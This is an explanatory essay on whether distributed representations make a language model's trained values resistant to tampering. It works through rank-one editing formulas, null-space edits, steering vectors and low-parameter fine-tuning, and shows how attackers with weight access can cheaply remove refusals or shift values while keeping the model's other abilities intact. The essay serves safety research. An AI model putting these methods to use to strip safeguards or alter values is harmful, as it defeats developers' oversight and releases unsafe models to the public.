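# Do distributed representations protect a model's learned values from targeted tampering?

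## The claim and how it can be tested

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to continue text. Its developers then train it to behave in certain ways, such as telling the truth and refusing to help someone build a weapon. This later training is part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the goals and principles people intend for them. If it succeeds, the model acquires something like values. Here, a value means a stable tendency to prefer some outcomes or actions over others, as measured by behaviour, without implying that the model has feelings or convictions.

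People other than the developer can often obtain a trained model and change it. Many models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make them up. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can modify such a model in any way they like, and that there is no reliable way to recall the copies. Targeted tampering is a deliberate change meant to alter chosen behaviour while leaving the model's other abilities intact. For example, a tamperer might want a model that writes software as well as before but never refuses a request.

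According to one argument, the structure of neural networks protects a capable model's values from targeted tampering, even though no one designed it to. Training spreads each value, such as honesty, over a vast number of internal settings that also serve grammar, arithmetic and general knowledge. Nobody could therefore remove a value without damaging the rest of the model, and a thief who tried would end up with a model too broken to be worth stealing.

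The argument requires the network to use distributed representations, in which each item involves many units or weights and each unit or weight serves many items. It also requires entanglement, meaning that what carries the value overlaps with what carries general ability, so changing one tends to change the other. Researchers have found this sort of overlap in some models. The inference from these two conditions is that any change big enough to remove the value must do serious harm elsewhere in the network. This inference is doubtful because, even when the overlap is heavy, a carefully chosen change may remove the value without seriously harming general ability.

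### Weights, activations and small updates

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. A large language model has billions of these weights, which hold what it has learned and stay fixed once training ends. The numbers that pass between units are called activations, and the model computes them anew for every input.

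The activations at any one layer form a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. An activation direction is a vector in this space along which some property of the model varies. In the best-known case, pushing the activations one way along a certain direction makes the model more likely to refuse a harmful request, and pushing them the other way makes it less likely to refuse.

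A lasting change to a model is a change to its weights. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small dataset, and each example shifts the weights slightly to make the desired answer more probable. Model editing skips ordinary training and directly computes a small weight change meant to alter a chosen response.

Either method can use a low-rank update, which can change many weights using comparatively few numbers. The weights between two layers form a table, or matrix. Suppose it has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. Multiplying every entry in one list of 4,096 numbers by every entry in another produces a table of the same size. Adding that table to the matrix can change all 16.8 million weights, although it was made from only 8,192 numbers. This is a rank-one update. Sixteen of them added together need 131,072 numbers, still less than 1 per cent of the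 number in the matrix. LoRA, the common training method of this kind, learns only the short lists. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) count LoRA among the techniques that have made tampering more accessible.

So a value may be spread over every weight in a matrix, and a change that can be specified with very few numbers may still alter it. Experiments are needed to find out whether such a change exists for a given value and what else it disturbs.

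### Lesions in rats, noise in networks

The idea that learned things have no single location is older than the digital computer. The American psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats to run mazes, injured parts of their cortex and tested what they had retained. Lashley (1930) reported in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* that small injuries had no effect or a temporary one. Larger injuries caused memory loss that grew with the extent of the damage and, within wide limits, did not depend on its position. The most capable animal he had studied had a cortex he had divided along the whole length of each hemisphere. He concluded that memory belongs to the total mass of tissue and not to individual cells, but he also mentioned the possibility that specialised cells exist and are scattered widely and evenly. Lesions cannot distinguish between these explanations because a knife cannot single out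 scattered cells.

Later experimenters did have a way to target scattered cells. In *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram* (2014), Redondo, Kim and colleagues tagged the scattered hippocampal cells that were active while mice had a frightening or rewarding experience, then reactivated them with light during an experience of the opposite kind. This switched the memory's emotional association from fear to reward, or from reward to fear. The same procedure failed in the amygdala, where individual cells seem to serve either fear or reward, but not both.

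In the 1980s the connectionists, who modelled mental processes with networks of simple units, gave distributed memory a working mechanism. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, described networks in which every connection helps to store many patterns, so no single memory has its own location. They trained a small network to link 20 written words to 20 arbitrary meanings through 20 intermediate units, and it reached 99.9 per cent accuracy. Removing one intermediate unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words instead of deleting one word, and the network failed 140 times in 10,000 tests with a unit missing. Adding noise to every connection of the intermediate units cut accuracy from 99.3 to 64.3 per cent. With retraining, the network recovered much faster than it had first learned, and even words left out of the retraining improved.

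Connectionists call this gradual decline graceful degradation, and such networks do have this property. But the same chapter also suggests why distributed storage may not protect against targeted changes. Hinton and colleagues explain that a network can learn a new item without erasing old ones if a very large number of weights each change very slightly in the direction that helps the new pattern. These changes add up for the new pattern, which they called a conspiracy effect, but mostly cancel out for unrelated patterns because some help and others hinder. A distributed network can therefore accept a precise change to one item, provided that whoever makes the change knows which way to move each weight. The change also affects related items. In the chapter's example, a network taught that chimpanzees like onions also partly extends the fact to gorillas.

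Hinton and colleagues cautioned that a system may have separate modules for different kinds of thing and spread its representations only within each module. People who cite distributed storage tend to leave this out. According to the retrospective *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), Lashley similarly held in his 1950 summary of his research that memories were located within functional areas of the cortex and distributed inside those areas. Distributed representations in a language model are therefore compatible with localisation, the finding that a behaviour depends mostly on an identifiable part of the network.

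### Composition and superposition

Connectionists used the word "distributed" in several ways, as the philosopher Tim van Gelder noted in 1991 and LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* also discusses. In one common sense, it means only that a representation is extended, with many units for each item. Extension accounts for resistance to damage, but it doesn't deter a tamperer, because a value spread over a million weights that served no other purpose could be deleted without harming the model's other abilities. The protection claim therefore also requires that the weights encoding a value be shared with those other abilities.

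Two different ways of sharing units are both called distributed representation. Olah (2023) separates them in an informal note, *Distributed Representations*, using an example of coloured shapes from a 1989 paper by Thorpe. Suppose that a network has to represent sixteen objects, made up of four shapes in four colours. Without sharing, it could reserve one unit for each object. With composition, it has four units for colours and four for shapes, and it represents a green square by switching on "green" and "square". With superposition, it packs all sixteen objects into four units, just as four binary digits can write sixteen numbers. No unit then means anything by itself, and each is on for half of the objects.

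These arrangements compete for the same limited set of patterns, since *m* on-off units have only 2^*m*. If *n* features can occur in any combination, they need 2^*n* patterns, so the units can represent at most *m* features. The same units can represent up to 2^*m* features if no two ever occur together, but later layers then need a non-linear step to read them out. Networks can mix the two arrangements because most features are usually absent, and combinations that rarely occur leave patterns free for more features. In such a mixture, it makes more sense to look for a feature in a direction, which is a weighted combination of units, than in any single unit.

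Olah's distinction applies directly to tampering, though he did not have tampering in mind. In a compositional code, honesty could be one independent feature that plays a part in thousands of different situations. A person could still turn it down without affecting other features, just as one can switch off "green" and leave "square" alone. Under heavy superposition, switching off any unit harms many items at once, and the protection claim relies on this. But the harm depends on the tool, because someone who can find the direction that carries a feature, and changes that instead of single units, may disturb neighbouring features only slightly.

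### Interwoven values or a better handle

If present models do not tie their values to their abilities tightly enough, a developer might try to train one that does, an idea known as structural value alignment. The model would first learn tasks in which it can succeed only by keeping track of what other agents want and need. As it acquired new abilities, the training would protect the weights that matter most to the value. Periodically, the model would generate new situations that involve the value and train on them, and a slightly perturbed version of the model would learn to reproduce the same behavior. Over many rounds, the value should become linked to each new ability, until bypassing it reduces general performance.

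This prediction has not been tested. The method's parts may work against one another, because protecting weights tends to make tasks share representations, while rehearsing old material tends to separate those representations. The network could also become denser, with more overlap between representations, without tying the intended values to anything. If the method did work, it would lock in a subtly wrong value from early training as firmly as a correct one, making it as hard for the developer to correct as for someone who stole the model.

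West and Aydin (2025), in an opinion column called *The AI Alignment Paradox*, expect ordinary alignment training to have nearly the opposite effect. They argue that this training sharpens a model's distinction between good and bad. Once that distinction is separate from everything else that varies inside the model, an attacker can reverse the model's behaviour along it without changing the rest. West and Aydin call this sign inversion. Their example is a question about Vladimir Putin. Let *v*(*x*) be the activations just before the model gives a neutral answer to the prompt *x*. Before an answer that favours Putin, the activations are roughly *v*(*x*) + *C*, where *C* is the same vector for every prompt. Adding *C* therefore turns a neutral answer into a favourable one, and subtracting it produces a hostile one. The better aligned the model, the more accurately such a vector separates good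 from bad, and the more easily an attacker can use it.

West and Aydin also describe attacks that leave the model's internals unchanged, such as using a second program to rewrite its answers to fit other values. No arrangement of weights could prevent that, so it is outside the scope of this question. They support their central claim with an argument and illustrations but no experiment. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives their premise some support, with evidence that alignment training makes the weights critical for harmful output more separable from those behind harmless abilities. This finding doesn't clearly favour attackers, because a defender might be able to remove a separable mechanism for harm.

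The disagreement is about whether, after training, a value overlaps with ability or has a separate direction, which can be measured. The answer may well depend on the training method. Ordinary alignment training could produce the easily targeted direction that West and Aydin fear, and some special training method could still produce the overlap.

### Accidents and attackers

A network can be robust to one kind of damage and not to another. Random damage affects weights regardless of what they do. Lashley's lesions and the noise in the 1986 network were of this kind, and distributed storage does reduce the harm they cause, to values and abilities alike.

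Untargeted retraining differs from targeted tampering because no one selects the weight changes for their effect on values. For example, a company may fine-tune a model on its own documents and unintentionally weaken the model's refusals, which Hossain and colleagues call accidental tampering. The weight changes are still far from random, because training selects them to improve performance on the new task.

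An informed attacker with white-box access, the ability to read and change a model's weights and internal states, can measure which weights and directions matter, try a change, inspect the result and try again. Hossain and colleagues build their tests around this situation and search through 40 configurations for each pairing of attack and model. Here the conspiracy effect helps the attacker, who can compute which way each weight should move. An attacker with access during training can also implant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Showing that a network tolerates noise therefore gives very little evidence that it resists these attacks.

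### What an experiment has to measure

Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can only hope to make this laborious. Hossain and colleagues found at least one highly effective attack on each of 21 open-weight models, which fits that view. It therefore makes more sense to ask how much effort it takes to remove a value than whether it can be removed. Tamper resistance is the effort needed to change the protected behaviour while keeping the model useful. Four measures help to quantify it.

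The size of the change can be measured by how many weights changed, how far they moved, or how many numbers are needed to describe the whole change. These measures can give very different answers. For example, a low-rank update can change every weight in a matrix but be described by relatively few numbers. An experiment should state which measure it reports.

The effort an attack requires can be measured in data, training steps, computing and expertise. Estimates of that effort depend on who tests the defence. A review by Casper and others, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best withstood only several hundred steps.

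Whether distributed representations protect a model's values depends on how much collateral damage tampering causes, meaning unintended changes to the model's other knowledge or abilities. Hossain and colleagues count tampering as successful only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, drops by no more than 10 per cent relative to the original. Without such a limit, an attack could count as successful even if the model agreed to every request but could no longer carry out most of them competently. MMLU-Pro is only one test, but it seems to be a fair indicator of general ability. When the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10 per cent, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10 per cent in 79 to 89 per cent of cases.

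A finer method compares the probabilities that the original and altered models give to each possible next word. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over all words of *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* and *q* are the two models' probabilities for the same word. It is zero when the probabilities are identical. *Thomson* (2026) applied it to a broad set of prompts after changing the weights of open-weight models to bring their expressed values into line with a written constitution. The paper reports large shifts in values with essentially no loss of capability, whereas simpler edits produced only part of the shift. The purpose was benign, but the weight changes would work the same way if an attacker made them, and they affected values well beyond refusal.

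Persistence is how long a change lasts under further training or use. It needs its own measure, as the noisy network of 1986 shows. The network's accuracy had fallen to 64.3 per cent, but most of what it had learned was still in the weights and came back quickly. A value that an attacker has suppressed, or a bad habit that a developer believed was gone, may likewise return after a little retraining.

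### Refusal as a stand-in for values

Most experiments in this field measure refusal, mainly because it is easy to measure by sending the model harmful requests and scoring the replies. StrongREJECT, which Hossain and colleagues use, scores each reply from 0 to 1 on how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is. Even tests of this one behaviour agree only loosely. Under tampering, increases in the StrongREJECT score correlated with increases on three other safety tests at 0.71, 0.66 and 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

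Values in the wider sense may diverge even more than that. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) treats alignment as a set of separate skills. Each skill *i* has a utility *u*ᵢ, which is high when the model gives high probability to the responses that count as ideal for that skill. If θ* is the original weights and θ the changed ones, the damage to the skill is *u*ᵢ(θ*) − *u*ᵢ(θ), and one skill can be damaged while another is not. In a small example from *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), a model refused 100 per cent of harmful prompts after harmless fine-tuning, but its score for wrongly refusing safe prompts had risen from 2.8 to 15.6. The model had become worse at telling harmful prompts from safe ones, and a test that used only harmful prompts would have missed this.

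Refusal is also unusually simple to learn because it is one fairly uniform act. Honesty and fairness must shape answers of every kind, so training may well store them more diffusely. The protection claim could therefore fail for refusal and still hold, at least in part, for values that nobody has yet tried as hard to remove.

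## The mathematics of editing a distributed memory

Spreading an item over many weights protects it from random damage but does little against a directed change. A single unit that adds up weighted inputs is enough to show why. A memory with four weights then shows when someone can change one stored item without changing the others. The formula researchers use to edit language models comes from the same calculation.

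### Random and matched changes

Suppose a unit has 10,000 inputs, each +1 or −1, and someone moves every weight by 0.001, either up or down. Each move shifts the unit's output by 0.001, up if the move and the input have the same sign and down if they don't. If the signs of the moves are random, the shifts mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1. If every move has the same sign as its input, nothing cancels and the output rises by 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, which is 100 times as much even though each weight moves equally far in both cases.

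The total effect of matched shifts grows in proportion to *n*, the number of weights, while that of random shifts grows in proportion to √*n*, so the ratio between them is 10 for 100 weights and 1,000 for a million. The more widely a network distributes an item, the more a test with random noise underestimates the effect of a directed change of the same size.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this arithmetic to explain why tiny alterations to an image can make a network misclassify it. They altered the inputs and held the weights fixed, but inputs and weights play the same role in a weighted sum. One of their classifiers told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. Shifting every pixel by a quarter of its range in the matched direction raised the error rate to 99 per cent. Training on images with random noise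 hardly helped. Networks trained that way still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of images with matched alterations, compared with 89 per cent for a network without that training. Training on matched alterations cut the error rate to 18 per cent.

A tamperer gets the matching signs from the gradient, which is the list of rates at which an output changes as each weight changes. For the unit above, the rate for each weight is its input. In a deep network the rates are less obvious, but backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, computes all of them in one backward pass from the output. This takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the network, and the method is the same for a thousand weights or a hundred billion.

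The contrast also appears in a full-sized language model. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compared random noise with a training method for removing hazardous knowledge, using an open-weight model with 14 billion weights. It measured the size of each change as the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. Noise of size 404 lowered the model's accuracy on questions about cyberattacks from 58.3 to 56.2 per cent, and its score on a general knowledge test from 78.8 to 74.0. The training method's directed change had a size of only 26, and lowered the accuracy on cyberattacks to 47.9 per cent and the general score to 78.2. A change about one-fifteenth as large therefore reduced the targeted knowledge five times as much and the general score about an eighth as much. The training method did not erase the hazardous knowledge, because brief retraining restored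 much of it, and the experiment targeted knowledge rather than a value.

Trial and error can also reveal which direction to change the weights in. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and tested the results. In larger models, a greater share of the random changes improved the score on a given task. The changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt others, so the gain came from picking the right ones. In one experiment, they drew 5,000 random changes, kept the best and let the altered models vote on each answer, which worked about as well as standard training. Some of the improvement came from better-formatted answers.

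This result is surprising given how the simple unit behaves. The best of 5,000 random sign patterns would shift that unit's output by only about 0.37, compared with 10 for the matched pattern. Guessing can still work in large models, which suggests that many different changes achieve the same improvement.

### A memory with four weights

Changing one output is therefore easy. The protection claim is about what happens to the other outputs, so the example needs more than one stored item. In a linear associative memory, each item has a key, a list of numbers that identifies it. The memory retrieves an item's output by computing the dot product of its key and the weights, which is the same weighted sum that a unit computes.

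Take four weights, *w* = (2, −1, 2, −1), and two keys, *k*₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and *k*₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2. The outputs are

*w* · *k*₁ = (2 − 1 + 2 − 1)/2 = 1

*w* · *k*₂ = (2 + 1 + 2 + 1)/2 = 3

Both items depend on every weight. Accidentally setting the first weight to zero lowers both outputs by 1, to 0 and 2. Deleting weights cannot remove either item without harming the other, which is the situation the protection claim describes.

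Adding (−1, −1, −1, −1) to the weights makes them (1, −2, 1, −2). The output for *k*₁ becomes (1 − 2 + 1 − 2)/2 = −1, while the output for *k*₂ is still (1 + 2 + 1 + 2)/2 = 3. The edit changes every weight that *k*₂ depends on, but its effects on the output for *k*₂ cancel exactly. There are 16 ways to move four weights up or down by 1, and only this one lowers the output for *k*₁ by 2. Random changes would rarely produce this edit, and with 10,000 weights they practically never would. Someone who knows the key can write the edit down directly, because it is −2*k*₁.

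The cancellation is exact because *k*₁ and *k*₂ are at right angles, so their dot product is zero. Real keys usually overlap, so an edit meant for one key also changes the outputs for others, which is called interference. For example, the original weights give an output of 2 for a third key, *k*₃ = (1, 1, 1, −1)/2. Its dot product with *k*₁ is 1/2, so it receives half of any change made along *k*₁. The edit that lowers the output for *k*₁ by 2 therefore also lowers the output for *k*₃ by 1, from 2 to 1.

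A different edit avoids it. Adding (−1, 0, −1, −2) changes the three outputs by

*k*₁: (−1 + 0 − 1 − 2)/2 = −2

*k*₂: (−1 − 0 − 1 + 2)/2 = 0

*k*₃: (−1 + 0 − 1 + 2)/2 = 0

This edit changes only the output for *k*₁, but it is larger than the earlier one. The length of an edit is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which was 2 for the earlier edit and is √6, or about 2.45, for this one.

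The clean edit lies along what remains of *k*₁ after subtracting the part that a mixture of *k*₂ and *k*₃ can reproduce. This remainder, (1, 0, 1, 2)/3, is at right angles to both protected keys, so a change along it can't affect their outputs. If the remainder has length *r*, the shortest clean edit that shifts the output by δ has length |δ|/*r*. Here *r* is about 0.82 and |δ| is 2, so the edit is about 2.45 long. The length *r* shrinks as *k*₁ overlaps more with the protected keys, and at *r* = 0.1 the same shift would need an edit of length 20.

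### When no clean edit exists

A clean edit is impossible only when the remainder is zero, meaning the key is a linear combination of the protected keys. Suppose the protected keys are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Half of their sum is *k*₁, so the output for *k*₁ is always half the sum of their outputs and can't change while both of those stay fixed. For any other key, a clean edit exists, however heavily the key overlaps with the protected ones. More overlap requires a larger edit, which is much weaker protection than the claim requires.

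A defender of the claim can reasonably reply that real networks have far more keys than dimensions. Four weights allow only four independent keys, and protecting all four would fix every weight. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove the corresponding result for a layer of a language model in *Keys to Robust Edits*. If the stored keys greatly outnumber the dimensions and span all of them, any new key is a linear combination of the old ones. This condition is likely to hold, since a layer processes a key for every word or word fragment of every text. In that case, no edit can leave all possible keys exactly as they were.

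But a tamperer does not need to be exact. Ordinary keys have large components along some directions and very little along others, so a change along one of the latter only slightly alters what the memory returns for those keys. The practical problem is to find the change that has the desired effect with the least total disturbance.

### The rank-one formula

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, solved this problem for transformers, the usual design for language models. Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block, in which two weight matrices process each position in the text separately. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix as a linear memory. Its outputs are lists of numbers, so each row of the matrix works like the four-weight memory, and all the rows share the same keys. The calculation uses these symbols:

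- *W* is the matrix before the edit, and *W*′ is the matrix after it.
- *K* is a matrix whose columns are the keys already in use, and *V* holds their outputs, so that *WK* ≈ *V*.
- *C* = *KK*ᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. It records how strongly the keys occupy each direction and is known as their uncentred covariance.
- *k*ₑ is the key of the item to be edited, and *v*ₑ is the output it should have.
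- Λ is a column of numbers, one for each row of the matrix, which the calculation determines.

Let Δ = *W*′ − *W* be the change. If *W* already fits the old pairs as closely as possible in the least-squares sense, the change adds exactly ‖Δ*K*‖² to the squared error, which is the sum of the squared disturbances to all the old keys. The task is to minimise this sum while requiring that *W*′*k*ₑ = *v*ₑ. Lagrange's method for minimising under a constraint gives the condition Δ*C* = Λ*k*ₑᵀ. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of *C*, and then choosing Λ to satisfy the requirement, gives

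*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*ₑ − *Wk*ₑ) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)ᵀ*k*ₑ)

The change is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, so it has rank one. The row, (*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)ᵀ, determines how strongly the edit affects the output for each key. The column, Λ, determines what the edit adds to the output, and is proportional to *v*ₑ − *Wk*ₑ, the gap between the output the editor wants and the one the memory currently gives.

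The factor *C*⁻¹, the covariance correction, shifts the edit from directions with more activity towards those with less. Without it, the formula gives the simple edit of the four-weight memory, and with a strong correction it gives the clean edit. For the cases in between, let *C* be the sum of an equal amount of background activity in every direction and *c* copies each of *k*₂ and *k*₃. A larger *c* means that these two keys occur more often.

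| *c* | Change to the weights | Length | Output for *k*₁ | Output for *k*₂ | Output for *k*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | none | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 | (−1, −1, −1, −1) | 2.00 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | (−0.92, −0.77, −0.92, −1.38) | 2.05 | −1 | 3.15 | 1.38 |
| 10 | (−0.96, −0.23, −0.96, −1.84) | 2.30 | −1 | 3.07 | 1.84 |
| Very large | (−1, 0, −1, −2) | 2.45 | −1 | 3 | 2 |

At *c* = 10 the edit is 15 per cent longer than the uncorrected one and removes most of the damage to *k*₃. To apply the formula, the editor needs only the key, the desired output and an estimate of *C*, and doesn't need to know what any single weight does. Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from a sample of Wikipedia text.

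In one example, the edit makes a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. The edit's key is the block's internal activity at the last part of the name, averaged over several short texts that end with the name. Experiments are needed to determine how well such edits work and what they damage.

### Interference in real models

Hu, Cao and colleagues, in *Knowledge in Superposition*, used the formula to work out how far an edit to one key disturbs another. If the edit to key *k*ᵢ changes its output by δ, the output for key *k*ⱼ changes by *p*δ, where

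*p* = (*C*⁻¹*k*ᵢ)ᵀ*k*ⱼ / (*C*⁻¹*k*ᵢ)ᵀ*k*ᵢ

In the uncorrected edit of the four-weight memory, *p* is 1/2 for *k*₃, so a change of −2 became a change of −1 at *k*₃. The disturbance vanishes only if the two keys are at right angles after whitening, a rescaling that makes the keys vary equally in every direction. The disturbances from repeated edits add up.

They calculated *p* for pairs drawn from 128 facts in several families of models, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, and found overlap in every layer they examined. Most of the coefficients were close to zero, but a few were large. In larger models the keys were closer to perpendicular to one another. If that trend extends to the representations that encode a model's values, entanglement would protect those values less in more capable models.

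Hu and colleagues conclude that lossless editing is possible only without superposition, which is true of the formula they studied but too strong a claim about editing in general. In the four-weight memory, *k*₁ and *k*₃ overlap and a lossless edit still exists. It requires a strict rule that the chosen keys must not change, whereas the formula compromises among all of them.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) imposes a rule of this kind. It takes a sample of keys to protect, *K*₀, and allows only edits Δ for which Δ*K*₀ = 0. These edits form the null space of *K*₀ and leave every protected output unchanged. The edit (−1, 0, −1, −2) is an example, with *k*₂ and *k*₃ as the protected keys.

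In a real model the guarantee is weaker. According to *BetaEdit* (2026), the null space is only approximate, so each edit slightly disturbs the protected knowledge, and these disturbances build up over many edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) adds that the null space has a limited number of dimensions and depends on a fixed sample of protected knowledge. Knowledge outside that sample has no guarantee. It is also unclear how much of the preservation is due to the restriction itself, so *FisherEdit* (2026) tests the restriction separately from the method's penalty on large changes.

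*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that the restriction also weakens the edit when the edited key lies largely in the busy directions. In the four-weight memory, suppose an editor removes the part of the simple edit that affects *k*₂ and *k*₃, without enlarging the rest. The output for *k*₁ then falls only to −0.33, instead of −1.

The clean edit can also carry over less well to rewordings of the edited input. For example, the input (1, 1, 1, 0)/2, which is halfway between *k*₁ and *k*₃, could be a rewording of *k*₁. The simple edit lowers its output by 1.5, and the clean edit lowers it by only 1. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) criticises the covariance correction for limiting generalisation in this way, and extends the criticism to null-space methods. This may matter more for values than for facts, because removing a value requires changing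 behaviour across a very wide range of inputs.

### Many weights, few numbers

A formula for one key would be a slow way to change how a model responds to every kind of request. Fine-tuning can do this, and research on intrinsic dimension shows how little information the resulting change may contain. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of adjustable numbers with which training can reach a satisfactory result. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured it by writing all the weights of a model as

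θ = θ₀ + *Pz*

Here θ₀ is the list of original weights, *z* is a short list of *d* numbers, and *P* is a fixed random matrix that converts *z* into a change to all the weights. Training adjusts only *z*. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest *d* for which this training reaches 90 per cent of the score from training every weight.

For RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, the estimate was 207 numbers for recognising paraphrases and 774 for recognising duplicate questions. For the smaller RoBERTa-Base, it was 896 for each task. Across a range of models, those with more weights generally needed fewer numbers, and the requirement also fell as a model's initial training went on. The 90 per cent criterion is fairly lenient. If full training gives 85 per cent accuracy on a yes-or-no task, 76.5 per cent is enough to meet the criterion, which is only about three-quarters of full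 training's improvement over guessing.

A random flat subspace tends to meet a set of solutions only if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the whole space. In three dimensions, for example, a random line will almost certainly miss another line but will usually hit a plane. If 207 random directions are enough, the satisfactory solutions must extend in all but about 207 of the several hundred million dimensions. This would leave much room for additional requirements, such as keeping other abilities intact. The experiments did not impose any, so they show that a few numbers can describe a satisfactory change, but not that the change leaves other abilities intact.

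Later work has reduced the numbers much further. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained a model with 7.6 billion weights on mathematics problems by adjusting just 13 numbers (26 bytes). Fixed matrices spread these numbers across the network along directions already prominent in its weights. Accuracy on a set of school-level word problems rose from 76 to 91 per cent, but some of that gain probably reflects how the model presented its answers, because the unaltered model scored 88.2 per cent on the same problems with a different test setup. The average over six problem sets, most of them harder, is better evidence. It rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent with 13 numbers, compared with 55.2 per cent when all the weights were trained.

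The result depends on the kind of training. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. When the model had to imitate worked solutions instead, training 13 numbers raised its accuracy on the word problems only to 83 per cent. They argue that imitation forces a model to store many irrelevant details of the solutions, while a reward carries little information beyond whether the answer was right.

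Adjusting so few numbers doesn't even require a gradient. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) adjusted between one and four numbers using a search that only ran the altered models and counted their correct answers. Across ten models, this search generally matched or outperformed gradient-based training, with about 30 per cent of the computation.

All of these studies concern abilities, and mathematics problems may be a favourable case because the models could already solve many of them. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, looked at behaviour more broadly, including traits such as answering in a particular language or persona. They split the effect of a weight change Δ*W* into two parts:

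Δ*Wz*(*x*) = Δ*W*μ + Δ*W*(*z*(*x*) − μ)

In this equation, *z*(*x*) is the activity that reaches the matrix when the model reads input *x*, and μ is the average of that activity over many inputs. Δ*W*μ is therefore a constant shift, while the other term varies with the input. Keeping only the constant shift from a LoRA update preserved 88 per cent of the newly trained traits, whereas removing the shift and keeping the rest preserved 33 per cent.

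They then trained constant shifts directly, with one list of numbers per layer. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, these shifts averaged 74.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.5 for LoRA and 62.0 for the unaltered models. Full fine-tuning changed every weight, but it also moved the internal activity in nearly the same direction for all inputs. On the tasks, unlike the traits, the part of the change that varied with the input could also produce most of the gain by itself, so the constant shift was sufficient there but not necessary.

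In the linear memory, μ is a component that all the keys share. Sharing makes it harder to edit a single fact, because the edit spills over onto other keys, but it helps someone who wants to change a general disposition, because one change along μ affects every input. The overlap that the protection claim relies on may therefore make some values easier to change, although a shift that affects every input could also disturb behaviour the tamperer wanted to keep.

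Not every behaviour reduces to a constant shift. When Gröger and colleagues taught the models an arbitrary code, such as a letter cipher, the shift taken from the LoRA update retained only 74 per cent of the gain, compared with 92 per cent for simple rules that the models could already follow. When they trained without the low-rank limit, the weight changes were far from rank one, even though most of their effect was still a constant shift. A much simpler change may therefore be able to reproduce most of the effect of a complex one produced by ordinary training.

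### Where the linear picture fails

The results above carry over only partly to a deep network, because each layer applies a non-linear step, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, between the weighted sums. If that step followed the four-weight memory, the edit that changes the first output from 1 to −1 would change it to 0 instead. A gradient is accurate only for very small changes, so a tamperer who wants a large effect has to take many small steps and recompute the gradient as the weights change. Training already works this way, so the need for small steps slows tampering but doesn't prevent it.

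The non-linear layers also limit what the editing formula can do. It gives a way to write a desired output into one matrix, but not the output that will make the rest of the network answer "Paris". Meng and colleagues find that output by optimisation, running the later layers and adjusting *v*ₑ until the answer becomes likely. They also limit how far the model's general description of the subject drifts. The algebra guarantees that the matrix will return *v*ₑ for the key *k*ₑ, but the effect on the whole model has to be tested.

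The keys are less stable than the four-weight example suggests. Yan and colleagues measured how similar a subject's key remained, after whitening, when the wording changed. Rephrasing the subject reduced the similarity from 1.0 to less than 0.4, and placing a long unrelated text in front of it produced similarities from 0.2 to 0.9. In their example, an edit that moves Slovenia to Antarctica can fail when the prompt refers to the "Republic of Slovenia". Unrelated subjects can also have overlapping keys, as with the basketball players Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant. Yan and colleagues describe an edit as a patch added on top of the old knowledge, which remains in the weights and can resurface when the key changes. Meng and colleagues also note that an edit to "The Space Needle is in Seattle" leaves the reverse statement, which starts from Seattle, unchanged.

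If an edit protects every key in a text, so that the edited matrix's outputs are exactly the same at every position, all the later layers receive the same activity and the model's answer to that text cannot change. The effects of small disturbances are harder to predict, because later layers may amplify or remove them. For example, if the non-linear step that reads items out of superposition ignores weak signals, it could remove slight interference from an edit, reducing the collateral damage.

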